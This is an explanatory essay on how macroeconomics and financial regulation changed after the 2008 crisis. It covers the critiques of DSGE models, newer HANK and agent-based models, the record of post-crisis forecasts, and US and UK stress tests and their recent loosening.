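Chari admitted that DSGE models were badly suited to very rare events, but said he knew of no method that handled them well. Christiano and colleagues doubted that the next generation of models would predict the time and nature of the next crisis.

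Defenders often compared economics to medicine. Ricardo Reis, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in 2018 that a doctor can understand heart attacks without being able to predict which patient will have one in the next two years, and that nobody calls medicine a failure when a patient dies unexpectedly. Chari defended the profession's methods with the same comparison, saying that when AIDS appeared, "we did not turn over medical research to acupuncturists."

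Some economists excused the models by saying they were never meant for crises that come once in a hundred years. Stiglitz compared this to a doctor telling a seriously ill patient that he treats only colds. He thought it matters little whether an economy grows by 3.1 or 3.2 per cent next year, so economists should judge a model mainly by how well it explains deep downturns.

The comparison with medicine holds for timing. But doctors who can't predict when a heart attack will happen still measure blood pressure, tell patients when they are at high risk, and know what to do when one happens. Economists before 2008 mostly failed by that standard too. Kocherlakota wrote that central bankers had desperately needed a playbook in September 2008 and that macroeconomics could not provide one.

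Chari's own testimony to Congress weakens the excuse. He said that economists already had "all the ingredients to see the problem", including models of financial crises in other countries and the theory of bank bailouts. If so, they could have warned that the risk was high even if they could not have predicted the year.

Other critics demanded too much of forecasters. CEPR (2011), a Washington think tank, attacked a Federal Reserve-funded study which had concluded that economists' best tools could not have predicted the fall in house prices with any certainty. CEPR replied that anyone with third-grade arithmetic could have recognised the $8 trillion housing bubble. Arithmetic can show that houses are expensive, but not when prices will fall or what will happen next. Dean Baker, who co-founded CEPR, saw the bubble earlier than most but wrongly forecast that US output would fall in 2007.

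### Convenience and conformity

Ricardo Caballero of MIT thought that few economists used the ingredients they had because they had forgotten that their simplifications were simplifications. In *Macroeconomics after the Crisis*, he wrote that the field had become "mesmerized with its own internal logic", confused precision about its own models with precision about the real economy, and was "fine-tuning" one kind of model when it should have been exploring many. In an interview that appeared in Conversable Economist's *The Pretense of Knowledge Syndrome in Macroeconomics* (2011), he said that economists adopt a useful short-cut, then everyone begins to use the same language, and eventually they take the short-cut for reality.

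Korinek described the unwritten rules that economists expect DSGE models to follow. One is that the model's future must go on forever, so economists will not accept a two-period model as DSGE even if it is dynamic, includes uncertainty and covers all markets. With an endless future, the standard methods work only if the economy always settles back towards a steady state, and a modeller who assumes this is less likely to worry about whether it will. Teachers who tell students to make a model "more rigorous" often just mean that the students should follow such rules.

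He also criticised how economists judge models. They often check whether a model reproduces the variances and correlations in the data, which can be a poor test for crises. For example, growth in one economy might always be one point above or one point below its average, equally often. In another, growth might be steady for 99 quarters and then fall 10 points below its usual rate in the hundredth. The variance of growth is about 1 in both, so a model of the first economy would pass the test on data from the second.

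When Stiglitz repeated these criticisms, Christiano and colleagues correctly answered that modellers use standard statistical methods, which provide a measure of fit. But when a model is linear and its shocks follow a bell curve, those methods also measure fit by averages, variances and correlations, so the problem with crises remains.

Colander (2010), in *Written Testimony of David Colander*, blamed funding incentives. He compared DSGE research to looking for keys under a lamppost because that is where the light is, which he thought was sensible for pure research as long as nobody expected to find the keys there. But macroeconomists had told him over drinks that they worked on DSGE models, and let people believe the models could guide policy, because they thought funders wanted it. He proposed that the NSF include dissenters and non-economists among its reviewers and pay some researchers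 to interpret models instead of building them.

Chari replied that the rules are needed because modellers who can assume any behaviour they like can explain almost anything and will give the wrong answers about policy. He also quoted a saying among macroeconomists that anyone with an interesting and coherent story can tell it in a DSGE model, and that if they can't, the story is incoherent. The first argument is good, but the saying comes close to proving Korinek's point, since by that standard any story that does not fit the method is incoherent.

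The evidence that journals and funders enforced conformity is weak. It is mostly economists' recollections, and nobody in this dispute compared the papers that journals rejected with those they accepted. Caballero's attack on the method appeared in a leading journal, the American Economic Association's Journal of Economic Perspectives, but that doesn't show whether the journal would have accepted a research paper that abandoned the method.

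### Extend the core or replace it?

These charges led economists to different conclusions about what to do next:

| Position | Who held it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the models | Kocherlakota, Chari, Christiano and colleagues | Keep the method and add what the crisis showed was missing |
| Loosen the rules | Caballero, Korinek, Colander | Let many kinds of model compete, with no single replacement |
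| Replace the core | Solow, Stiglitz, Storm | Start from different assumptions |

Stiglitz listed eight parts of the standard model, including its theories of consumption, expectations, investment and finance, that he thought were too flawed to provide even a good starting point. He said economists who kept adding frictions to the model were like followers of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who put the earth at the centre and needed ever more circles to explain how the planets move.

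Stiglitz and the defenders of DSGE models drew on some of the same research. Stiglitz wanted economists to start from the failures of real markets, such as lenders knowing too little about borrowers, and he named Bernanke and Gertler, and Kiyotaki and Moore, among those who had done so. Christiano and colleagues cited Bernanke's work with Gertler as proof that DSGE models already included finance. The two sides disagreed about whether this research belonged at the centre of macroeconomics or was an addition to a model that works without it.

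Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, wanted to put DSGE models in a museum. He rejected even a plan by David Vines and Samuel Wills to demote them to "toy" models for a quick first look at a question. One of his ten objections was that the models treat banks as if they lend out savings, when in fact a bank creates new money whenever it makes a loan. He cited Zoltan Jakab and Michael Kumhof, who found that banks have much larger effects on the economy once a model allows for this. But Jakab and Kumhof used a DSGE model to show it, which suggests that DSGE models can address at least some of Storm's objections.

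Storm complained that a competent modeller can use a DSGE model to prove anything. Chari agreed that any coherent story would fit into one but saw this flexibility as a strength. If both are right about the flexibility, an economist learns little from seeing a DSGE model of a crisis. She needs to know whether the model also fits evidence that its builder did not use.

*Core models in macroeconomics* (2020), a survey of the debate, found nine different meanings of the term "core model" and few attempts to defend having one. The best argument it found was that economists who share a framework can trace a disagreement to a particular assumption and then look for data to settle it. The drawback is that they may all neglect the same thing. Simon Wren-Lewis, a British economist, argued that if economists had kept developing their older models, which were built from estimated equations, somebody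 would have added finance to one. When the crisis came, Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the European Central Bank, found that he had to rely on history instead of economic theory.

Christiano and colleagues believed that there was "simply no credible alternative" to DSGE models, and that policymakers had shown this by continuing to use them. But a model's use is weak evidence of its quality. In 2006 Gregory Mankiw, who had chaired President George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, had also judged modern macroeconomic research by whether policymakers used it, but he argued that they used it little because it didn't help them much.

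The critics who wanted to replace the core did not have a strong forecasting record either. Wynne Godley's forecasts were among the best from outside the mainstream, but they missed how deep the recession would be. Most contributors to a 2018 collection edited by Vines and Wills preferred changing the core to abandoning it. The collection's summary called for financial frictions, different kinds of household, a looser treatment of expectations and a better account of how people and firms behave.

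## What changed in macroeconomic research?

Theoretical articles in leading journals used DSGE models more often after the 2008 crisis than before it. For *Macroeconomic Research, Present and Past*, Glandon, Kuttner and colleagues (2023) classified 1,894 articles by hand, drawn from ten leading journals and nine different years between 1980 and 2018. In 1980, before the method existed, none of the theoretical articles used a DSGE model. The share rose at every later count and reached nearly half in 2016–18.

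The content of the models changed more. In 1980, 26 per cent of articles included a bank or some kind of financial friction. The share fell to about 17 per cent in 1990 and reached 42 per cent in 2016–18. The recovery had begun by 2000, so the crisis strengthened an existing trend. The count also supports the reply to critics that economists had never stopped studying finance.

Glandon and colleagues also recorded how many DSGE papers departed from the usual assumptions:

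| Feature of the model | 2000 | 2006–10 | 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that differ, for example in wealth or skills | 10% | 15% | 29% |
| Expectations that are not rational, or unusual preferences | 27% | 19% | 25% |
| More than one possible outcome | 0% | 6% | 9% |

Models with unequal households spread fastest. Models with more than one possible outcome, which economists need to describe bank runs, remained uncommon. Models that departed from rational expectations were no more common than in 2000, although critics had attacked that assumption as much as any other.

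Economists also tested their theories less often. In 1990, 32 per cent of articles compared an economic theory with data in a way that could have refuted it. By 2016–18, only 7 per cent did. Most of the articles that replaced them either adjusted a model until it reproduced certain features of the data or used a model to estimate the effect of a policy. This is worrying for a method so flexible that, according to its defenders, it can be used to tell any coherent story.

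Economists got better data. Among articles that used statistical methods, the share with data on individual people, firms or products doubled from 28 per cent in 2000 to 56 per cent in 2016–18. But about half of the statistical articles in 2016–18 used data that are not freely available, which makes their results harder for other researchers to check.

### Banks and the lower limit on interest rates

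Before the crisis, most financial frictions in macroeconomic models limited how much firms could borrow. Later work paid more attention to heavily indebted banks and households, as Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) note in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*. A limit on banks, unlike a limit on firms, can reduce credit to firms whose own net worth has not fallen. Suppose a bank has made loans of 100 and must have capital worth at least a tenth of its loans. Its capital is exactly 10. If borrowers default on 2, its capital falls to 8 and it can lend only 80, so healthy firms lose credit because of other firms' defaults.

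Economists also had to account for the lower limit on interest rates. A central bank can't cut its rate much below zero, because people would hold cash instead. If inflation falls to 1 per cent and output to 8 per cent below trend, a central bank following Taylor's rule would cut its rate from the usual 4 per cent to −1.5 per cent, with 1.5 points of the cut due to lower inflation and 4 points due to lower output. If the actual rate is stuck at zero, it is 1.5 points higher than the rule prescribes. If people then expect inflation to fall further, the real interest rate rises and spending weakens again.

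A linear model can't account for the zero lower bound on interest rates, because its policy rule can set a rate below zero. *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Cai, Del Negro and colleagues, 2018) describes how economists at the New York Fed dealt with this. They made the model's expected interest rates match those in financial markets, since investors already knew about the bound. The model then treated any gap between these rates and its own rule as a policy that the central bank had announced in advance. The gap could hurt the economy if the bank was stuck at zero when the rule called for a lower rate, or help it if the bank had promised to keep rates lower than the rule would. The drawback was that the model no longer produced an independent forecast of interest rates.

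### How unequal households change the effect of a rate cut

Heterogeneous agent New Keynesian (HANK) models replace the single household with many that differ in wealth and income. In the three-equation model, a rate cut raises spending because saving pays less. But many real households have almost no savings and cannot easily borrow, so a lower interest rate does little for them directly, and they spend more when their income rises.

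A simplified version with only two kinds of household shows how this works. Suppose that savers normally account for 70 per cent of income and spending, and that a rate cut makes them spend 1 per cent more whatever they earn. The other households account for 30 per cent and spend everything they earn. The savers' response raises total spending by 0.7 per cent. One person's spending is another's income, so if all incomes rise in step, the households without savings also have 0.7 per cent more to spend. That adds 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21 per cent, to total spending, which raises incomes again. The total effect is

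0.7 + 0.21 + 0.063 + … = 0.7 / (1 − 0.3) = 1 per cent.

A model with a single saving household would also give 1 per cent extra spending, but in this model almost a third of that comes from people who ignored the interest rate.

The strength of monetary policy depends partly on who gets the extra income it generates. People without savings may be the first to lose their jobs in a recession and the first to be rehired. If their incomes rise by 1.5 per cent whenever total income rises by 1 per cent, the effect of the interest-rate cut is 0.7 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.3 per cent. If their incomes rise by only 0.5 per cent, perhaps because they lose benefits when they find work, the effect is 0.7 / (1 − 0.15), or about 0.8 per cent.

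Full HANK models have many levels of wealth and are much harder to solve. Blanchard thinks a model with two kinds of household captures much of what matters, and would like economists to use it as their basic model. He would also make the people in it somewhat short-sighted, which reduces the implausibly large effect of interest rates expected in the distant future. Research on households that face borrowing limits has also helped economists understand consumption without assuming the strong habits that earlier modellers used to make their models fit.

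According to Poledna and colleagues, economists have rarely used HANK models, which include unequal households, for forecasting. So most of the evidence on whether the new models forecast better comes from those with financial frictions, even though unequal households were the fastest-growing addition.

### The New York Fed's forecasts after 2010

The New York Fed's staff began forecasting with a DSGE model in mid-2010 and added a financial accelerator and credit spread data the same year. Del Negro and Schorfheide had tested such models retrospectively on the events of 2008. Cai and colleagues examined forecasts the staff had actually made between March 2011 and March 2016.

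The model's growth forecasts were about as accurate as the Blue Chip average at every horizon up to two years. They were nearly as accurate as those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but its inflation forecasts were somewhat less accurate than the Survey's. This is a good result for one model, since an average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a single one.

The model did even better against the Fed's policymakers, who publish their individual projections. Recoveries from deep recessions had usually been fast, and early in 2011 the policymakers expected growth to exceed 4 per cent. The model predicted a slow recovery, and growth through 2013 was much closer to its forecast. Its inflation forecasts were less accurate than the policymakers' for the first two years ahead.

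To test whether financial frictions explained the success, the staff reran the forecasts with two versions of the Smets–Wouters model, one with frictions and one without. *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the version with frictions came close to the Blue Chip average, while the version without them did far worse, especially on growth. The version without frictions explained the recession by temporary shocks and so forecast a quick return to normal. When growth stayed weak, it explained the error by more temporary shocks and again forecast a quick return. In the version with frictions, financial shocks had very persistent effects.

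This is the best evidence that the reforms improved forecasting, but it concerns only one recovery. The comparison with policymakers uses 16 forecasts made three years ahead and six made four years ahead. Many of these cover the same years, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The model also relied on the staff for an estimate of growth in the current quarter and for the interest rates that markets expected. In the later years, the model tended to forecast too little inflation, while the policymakers forecast too much.

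### Financial frictions in normal times

Kolasa and Rubaszek (2014), in *Forecasting with DSGE models with financial frictions*, tested how well three models forecast the American economy in calm years and in the crisis. One was a standard DSGE model without financial frictions. Another added the financial accelerator for firms. The third added housing and limited how much households could borrow based on the value of their homes. They made forecasts for each quarter from 1990 to 2010 and judged those for the crisis, from late 2007 onwards, separately.

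In the calm years before the crisis, adding the frictions to the standard model improved its forecasts of some variables and worsened its forecasts of others. It also made the estimates of uncertainty less accurate, because the standard model's forecast ranges were already too wide and the frictions usually widened them further.

During the crisis, the housing model clearly forecast best, with typical errors for output, consumption and investment 15 to 35 per cent smaller than the standard model's. The financial accelerator for firms gave mixed results, and made the forecasts of investment and hours worked worse. So even an economist who had decided in 2006 to add a financial friction could have picked one that did little to improve the forecasts.

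The housing model's success is less impressive given its errors before the crisis. The table gives the average error in forecasts of the level of output. A plus sign means the forecast was too high.

| | Standard model | Housing model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis, one year ahead | +0.6% | −1.3% |
| During the crisis, one year ahead | +3.4% | +0.9% |
| Before the crisis, two years ahead | +0.3% | −2.9% |
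| During the crisis, two years ahead | +6.8% | +4.0% |

The housing model's two-year-ahead forecasts were about 3 per cent lower than the standard model's in both periods. They were too low in the good years, and being lower made them look more accurate in the bad ones. At one year ahead, the gap widened from 1.9 to 2.5 points in the crisis, so the housing data probably gave some real warning. But at both horizons, most of the housing model's advantage in the crisis came from a gap that already existed before it.

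Kolasa and Rubaszek recommend keeping all three models. A simple average of the models' forecasts was usually more accurate than the standard model's forecasts, even before the crisis, though during the crisis it was mostly less accurate than the housing model's. Forecasters who use an average also don't need to know in advance what sort of recession is coming.

### An economy simulated person by person

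Some economists wanted to abandon the DSGE method altogether. The best-developed alternative is the agent-based model, a computer simulation of many separate people, firms and banks that follow simple rules. The simulated people don't work out the best possible plan, and supply need not equal demand.

Poledna and colleagues built one of Austria at full scale, with one simulated person or organisation for each real one. It has about 4.7 million people who work or are looking for work, 4.1 million who are not, and firms in 62 industries. Each simulated quarter runs as follows:

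1. Firms and households forecast growth and inflation with a simple formula based on the latest value. They re-estimate the formula as new figures arrive.
2. The computer draws random shocks to these forecasts and to exports, imports and government spending.
3. Firms apply for loans and choose workers from among the applicants, in random order. The bank refuses a loan if the firm already has too much debt or if the bank itself has too little capital.
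4. Firms produce, and customers visit them at random, with a higher chance of choosing firms that are large or cheap. Some customers may find the shelves empty, and some firms may be left with unsold goods.
5. The computer updates everyone's accounts. A firm that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt.

In an agent-based model, one firm's bankruptcy can spread to others. The failed firm's suppliers lose a customer and its workers lose their wages, so both spend less. The bank writes off the firm's loan, which reduces the bank's capital and may force it to refuse credit to other firms. These links follow from the model's accounts, whereas a DSGE modeller has to add each one deliberately.

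Chari's warning about modellers who can assume any behaviour they like also applies to agent-based models. For years, their builders mostly showed that their simulations had realistic booms and busts, which is a weak test. Poledna and colleagues instead took most of their numbers from official statistics, such as the census and tax records of the national accounts, and then tested their model's forecasts.

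"Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model" (Poledna et al., 2023) tests a model's forecasts from 39 different starting quarters between 2010 and 2019. Each forecast is the average of 500 runs. The paper concludes that the model can compete with vector autoregressions and with a DSGE model of the Smets–Wouters type, and describes it as the first agent-based model to do so.

This shows that the method can produce usable forecasts, but it is little evidence of whether the method would have helped in 2007. The test period contained no banking crisis, and the DSGE model they compared it with had no financial frictions, though they acknowledge that adding them could improve it. Averaging 500 runs also hides the few that end in disaster, which a central bank would most want to see.

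Later results have been encouraging but uneven. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) describes a model of the world economy whose forecasts had smaller errors than a simple statistical benchmark for every variable considered in 33 of 38 countries. In the same test, the model from Poledna's institute hardly improved on the benchmark for inflation, with a typical error between 2 per cent larger and 4 per cent smaller, depending on the forecast horizon.

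### How far the alternatives got

Agent-based models rarely appeared in the leading journals. Glandon and colleagues found them in only 12 of the 1,894 articles they reviewed, and 11 of those 12 were published in one journal in 2016 and 2017.

Agent-based models did better at central banks. Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, reviewed research from 24 central banks and several other public bodies. Most of it dealt with financial stability, where the standard models had been weakest, for example how one bank's failure could spread to others. But the review defined agent-based models broadly, including most models of banking networks and many stress tests, which makes the method look more popular than a narrower definition would. Romain Plassard, who studied the history of agent-based models at the Bank of England, found that they had informed only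 its financial stability policy.

Central banks have also begun to build such models for forecasting. *CANVAS* (Hommes, He and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent-based model of Canada for forecasting and interest-rate policy, meant to complement traditional models. When the Bank of Canada published an earlier version of *CANVAS*, it still based its projections mainly on two older models. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) lists software from the Bank of Italy and an extension designed to forecast crises. In the 2026 version of their review, Borsos and colleagues describe agent-based models as effective complements to other tools, with "substantial room for improvement".

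Reformers also tried to change which economic research got funded. In 2009 the financier George Soros pledged $50 million to start the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which funds research outside the usual approaches. Some of its influence is visible in work on agent-based models. Three of the six economists who reviewed central banks' use of these models also had posts at the institute's partner organisation at Oxford. In Britain, the government-funded Economic and Social Research Council paid for the Rebuilding Macroeconomics network, which brought economists together with researchers from other subjects.

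The CORE project, with early support from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, tried to change how economics is taught. Its free online textbook, *The Economy*, introduces students to inequality, economic history and the financial crisis alongside theory. This partly addresses the complaint by Hodgson and the other signatories that economists learn too little history. But CORE began with first-year students, and the signatories' complaint was mainly about the graduate programmes that train researchers. A new first-year course could take decades to change who builds a central bank's models, if it ever does.

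### Blanchard's survey

For a conference in March 2025, Blanchard asked 50 prominent researchers about the state of macroeconomics, and 27 answered. Seventeen said economists had largely converged on methods and on the main causes of fluctuations, six disagreed, and four took no position. Asked whether the field was converging in the right direction, 17 said yes and six said no. Twenty-four thought slow-moving prices or wages were essential for explaining fluctuations, though several accepted the assumption only for lack of a better one.

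Respondents agreed much more about how to build a model than about what causes recessions. Many of the comments were less favourable than the votes. One respondent compared macroeconomics to physics in the late 19th century, "complacent in a consensus methodology", and dismissed HANK models as complicated additions with little practical use. Another thought that economists relied too much on linear methods and were poorly equipped for questions that need other methods. A third said that DSGE models had done more harm than good in practical policymaking.

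Blanchard agreed with some of this. He endorsed Caballero's complaint that journal editors sometimes expect a paper about one mechanism to include a model of the whole economy. He also worried that better theory might not be enough to foresee the next crisis. In 2008 the damage spread through links between particular financial institutions, and economists may again lack detailed information about such links when they need it.

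Even so, he wrote that, 17 years later, he would "double down" on his August 2008 statement that the state of macroeconomics was good. He accepted that the profession had missed the complexity and importance of the financial system, but said that economists had been building a structure they could agree on and extend.

Blanchard's survey is weak evidence for that verdict. He conceded that he had asked only mainstream researchers, most of whom belonged to the National Bureau of Economic Research. People who have succeeded with a method are likely to think well of it, and he did not ask those who reject it. He replied that critics outside the mainstream had not agreed on an alternative. That is true, but a field can be heading in the wrong direction even if nobody has agreed on a better one.

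He ended by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI system, what makes a science mature. Claude listed eight criteria, and he scored macroeconomics seven and a half out of eight. He deducted half a point for predictive power, which he marked as "limited".

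## What changed at central banks and in government?

Central banks were slow to change their main forecasting models after 2008. The Bank of England introduced a new one, COMPASS, in 2011. It was a DSGE model with no banks in it, and the Bank's economists used a collection of smaller models to cover what it left out.

Institutions changed much more. Regulators made banks hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. Governments created committees to monitor the whole financial system and offices to make or check official forecasts. Many of these reforms did not depend on the forecasting model being right. A bank with enough capital, for example, can survive a recession that nobody predicted.

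### How a stress test works

A stress test doesn't require anyone to say how likely a recession is. Supervisors write down a bad scenario and calculate what it would do to each bank. When it announced its scenarios for 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) warned that they were not forecasts. The steps of its annual test are shown here with the results that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in June:

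1. **Scenario.** Unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 per cent, output falls by 4.6 per cent, house prices by 30 per cent, commercial property by 39 per cent and shares by 58 per cent.
2. **Losses.** The Fed's models combine the scenario with data on each bank's loans and investments. The 32 banks in the test lose almost $708 billion over nine quarters.
3. **Capital left.** The models add the income the banks would still earn. Capital is measured as a percentage of assets, with risky assets counting for more than safe ones. For the 32 banks together, it falls from 12.8 per cent to 11.2 per cent at its lowest point. The legal minimum is 4.5 per cent.
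4. **Consequence.** The size of the fall normally determines how much extra capital each bank must hold. A bank that holds too little has to limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

The extra requirement is called the stress capital buffer. According to the American law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), it equals the fall in the capital ratio plus four quarters of planned dividends, and is never less than 2.5 per cent. If a bank's ratio falls from 12 per cent to 9 per cent in the scenario and its planned dividends are worth 0.5 per cent, its buffer is 3.5 per cent. The bank must hold this on top of the 4.5 per cent minimum, so it needs at least 8 per cent. If it entered the recession with exactly 8 per cent, it could take the losses, pay the dividends and still meet the minimum.

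The 2026 stress-test scenario closely resembles the Great Recession, in which output fell by about 4 per cent, according to the latest official data, and unemployment peaked at 10 per cent. A bank that passes has therefore shown mainly that it could survive another crisis like that of 2008.

The calculation also leaves out panic. By the end of the nine quarters, the banks' capital is back at 12.7 per cent, largely because they keep earning money throughout the recession. Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, acknowledges in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that the test ignores the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble together. In the earlier shadow-bank example, this would mean counting the first loss but not the run it made possible. Barr argues that the models should make cautious assumptions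 to compensate.

### Why earlier tests found so little

Banks and supervisors already used stress tests before the crisis. In *Macro stress tests and crises* (December 2009), Alfaro and Drehmann looked at 30 countries that had suffered banking crises since 1974. Over a third of these countries had published stress tests as part of an International Monetary Fund (IMF) assessment between 2005 and the middle of 2007. In the overwhelming majority of these tests, the banks appeared sound even in very severe scenarios.

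One possible reason is that testers took their scenarios from history. To check this, Alfaro and Drehmann built a simple model of economic growth for each of 43 banking crises, using only data from before the crisis. They found the model's worst past error, assumed that it happened again a year before the crisis, and compared the resulting fall in growth with the real one. For example, if a country's growth had at worst been 3 percentage points below the model's forecast, the test would assume a 3-point shortfall.

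| Crises | Number | Test milder than the real event |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Began in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of high growth | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of low growth | 14 | 36% |

Stress tests based on past data were therefore least useful after a boom, when a warning would have been most valuable. The comparison with actual crises is somewhat unfair to the tests, because the banking crisis itself caused part of the fall in growth. But almost no stress-testing model of the time allowed for that feedback. The models assumed that a weak economy damages banks, yet only just over half of the crises followed weak or unstable growth.

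In *Why banks failed the stress test* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, gives a British example of the same problem. British banks had to simulate the kind of stress that happens once in 25 years. The worst growth in the 25 years before 2007 was −1.4 per cent, but one-in-25-year events averaged −3.8 per cent over the much longer historical record.

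Haldane also describes a seminar before the crisis at which officials asked bankers why their own stress tests were so mild. One banker replied that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. In a shock that bad, he said, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. This is only one anecdote, but more years of data would not have fixed the incentive problem it describes.

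### What the 2009 test changed

In early 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American bank holding companies. It gave them all the same adverse scenario, so no bank could choose a mild one, and its supervisors challenged the banks' own estimates. On 7 May it published each bank's results, which supervisors normally keep secret. Ten of the banks needed more capital, $75 billion in total. The Treasury had promised to supply whatever they could not raise from investors, but only GMAC, a car lender, needed more government money to fill its gap.

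The scenario was less severe than it looked. In it, unemployment averaged 8.9 per cent in 2009, while the actual average was 9.3 per cent. But investors could now compare the banks, and they knew any shortfall would be filled.

Europe's test a year later suggests that publishing results is not enough. In July 2010 European supervisors announced that only seven of 91 banks had failed the test, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The American test had both a more credible scenario and a promise of capital. The effects of these two differences are hard to separate, and the American government was also guaranteeing bank debt at the time.

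American banks came through the 2020 pandemic without a crisis. Barr (2026), in *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, credits both their higher capital and massive government support, so the episode did not test the reforms on their own.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 is a clearer example of what the tests could miss. The bank had bought long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. It had grown too recently to be included in the Fed's annual test. The test might not have caught the problem anyway, because interest rates fell in that year's severe scenario. Rates also fall in the main scenarios for 2025 and 2026.

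### Loosening the tests

Congress wrote the American stress tests into law in 2010. From 2011 the Fed could reject a bank's capital plan, either because its capital figures were too low or because the bank managed its risks badly. A 2018 law exempted many smaller banks from the tests. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the Fed largely gave up the power to object to poor risk management in 2019, and in 2020 it replaced the pass-or-fail result with the stress capital buffer.

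Banks complained that their requirements jumped from year to year because of secret models. Randal Quarles, who had led supervision at the Fed, said in 2023 that the way it ran the tests was illegal, because the public had no chance to comment on rules that set banks' requirements. Banking groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models in full and to invite comments on each year's scenario.

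Defenders of publication have a good case, because the models determine how much capital private companies must raise, and outsiders may find mistakes in them. Barr objects that banks will adapt to a model once they can read it. Suppose the model projects losses of 4 per cent on two kinds of loan, but a bank knows that one kind would lose 8 per cent. That kind probably pays more interest and requires no extra capital, so the bank will make more of those loans. This is the Lucas critique applied to supervision. The model may have been accurate on past loans, but publishing it changes which loans banks make. If many banks exploit the same error, they will also suffer the losses at the same time.

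Barr also expects banks to object only where the models are too harsh, so public comment would gradually lower requirements. He called the likely result "illusory comfort".

The Fed also proposed changes to the models. It estimated that in 2024 and 2025 these would have raised the banks' capital ratios after stress by 0.29 of a percentage point on average and reduced required capital by about 2.2 per cent. Barr said that the new loss models alone would have raised the ratios by about a full point. A new model of banks' income offset most of that increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies on estimates that the banks supply and have reason to make optimistic.

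In February 2026 the Fed's board froze the existing capital buffers until 2027, so the 2026 stress test results did not affect them. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* and said that changes to the models had also made that year's test milder. The Fed described the changes as limited. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform.

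The board approved the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two tests. The Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level (Bao Yilong, 2026, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn). Averaging also delays the response to new risks. If the right buffer for a bank rises from 3 per cent to 5 per cent, the bank will have to hold only 4 per cent in the first year.

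Barr would instead have stopped using stress test results to set capital requirements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* adds that he wanted higher minimum requirements in exchange. Supervisors could then have tried unusual scenarios without a dispute over how much each one would cost the banks. That seems the better design, but only if the minimum requirements were actually raised.

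Barr calculated that by June 2026 the stress-test changes and other proposals had cut the capital required of the eight largest American banks by 6 per cent, or $60 billion.

Britain has also relaxed its approach, though less sharply. The Bank of England's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) records that it now runs its main bank stress test every two years instead of every year, with smaller exercises in between. The Bank has lowered its benchmark for the capital the banking system needs from about 14 per cent of risk-weighted assets to about 13 per cent. It attributes this to better risk management and stronger balance sheets.

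### Who watches the whole system?

The British Academy found that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA had shared the job of spotting dangers to the financial system and had failed at it. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which gained its legal powers in 2013, now has that job. It is part of the Bank and has 13 members, including five outsiders and a non-voting Treasury official. It can order the two regulators that replaced the FSA to take certain measures and can make recommendations to anyone.

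The FPC also sets the countercyclical capital buffer, which banks build up in ordinary times and can use in bad ones. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, the committee cut the buffer from 1 per cent to zero so that banks could absorb losses and keep lending. It could do this without having forecast a pandemic. By March 2026 the buffer had been raised to 2 per cent, which the committee considers its normal level.

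In 2010, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a council of existing regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. Its strongest power is to place a nonbank financial company under the Fed's supervision if the company's failure could threaten the financial system. Congress gave it this power in response to the growth of shadow banking outside the Fed's authority.

FSOC has hardly been able to use this power. It designated four companies, including the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge overturned the decision, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. FSOC released the last of the four in 2018. Each designation applies to a single company, which can challenge it in court, whereas the FPC's buffer applies to every bank. Having several regulators on the council also makes it easier for each to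 protect its own jurisdiction.

### Testing banks and funds together

Even the FPC missed a danger it had examined in 2018, when it looked at pension funds' use of borrowed money to increase their exposure to British government bonds. In September 2022 the government announced large unfunded tax cuts, and the price of these bonds fell sharply. Many pension funds had borrowed in this way and had to sell bonds to meet demands for cash, which pushed the price down further, until the Bank of England stepped in as a buyer. Past data had again understated how far yields could rise. The Bank later told Parliament that the four-day rise in yields on 30-year bonds was more than twice as large as any since 2000.

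The Bank designed its first system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024, to find this sort of spiral. About 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes and funds took part. Each described what it would do in a sudden market shock, and the Bank checked whether their plans were compatible. Suppose three funds each plan to raise 10 by selling bonds, and all expect the same bank to buy them. If the bank is willing to buy only 15, at least one fund's plan will fail, although each plan looked sensible by itself. In the actual exercise, some funds expected to borrow more from banks than the banks were willing to lend.

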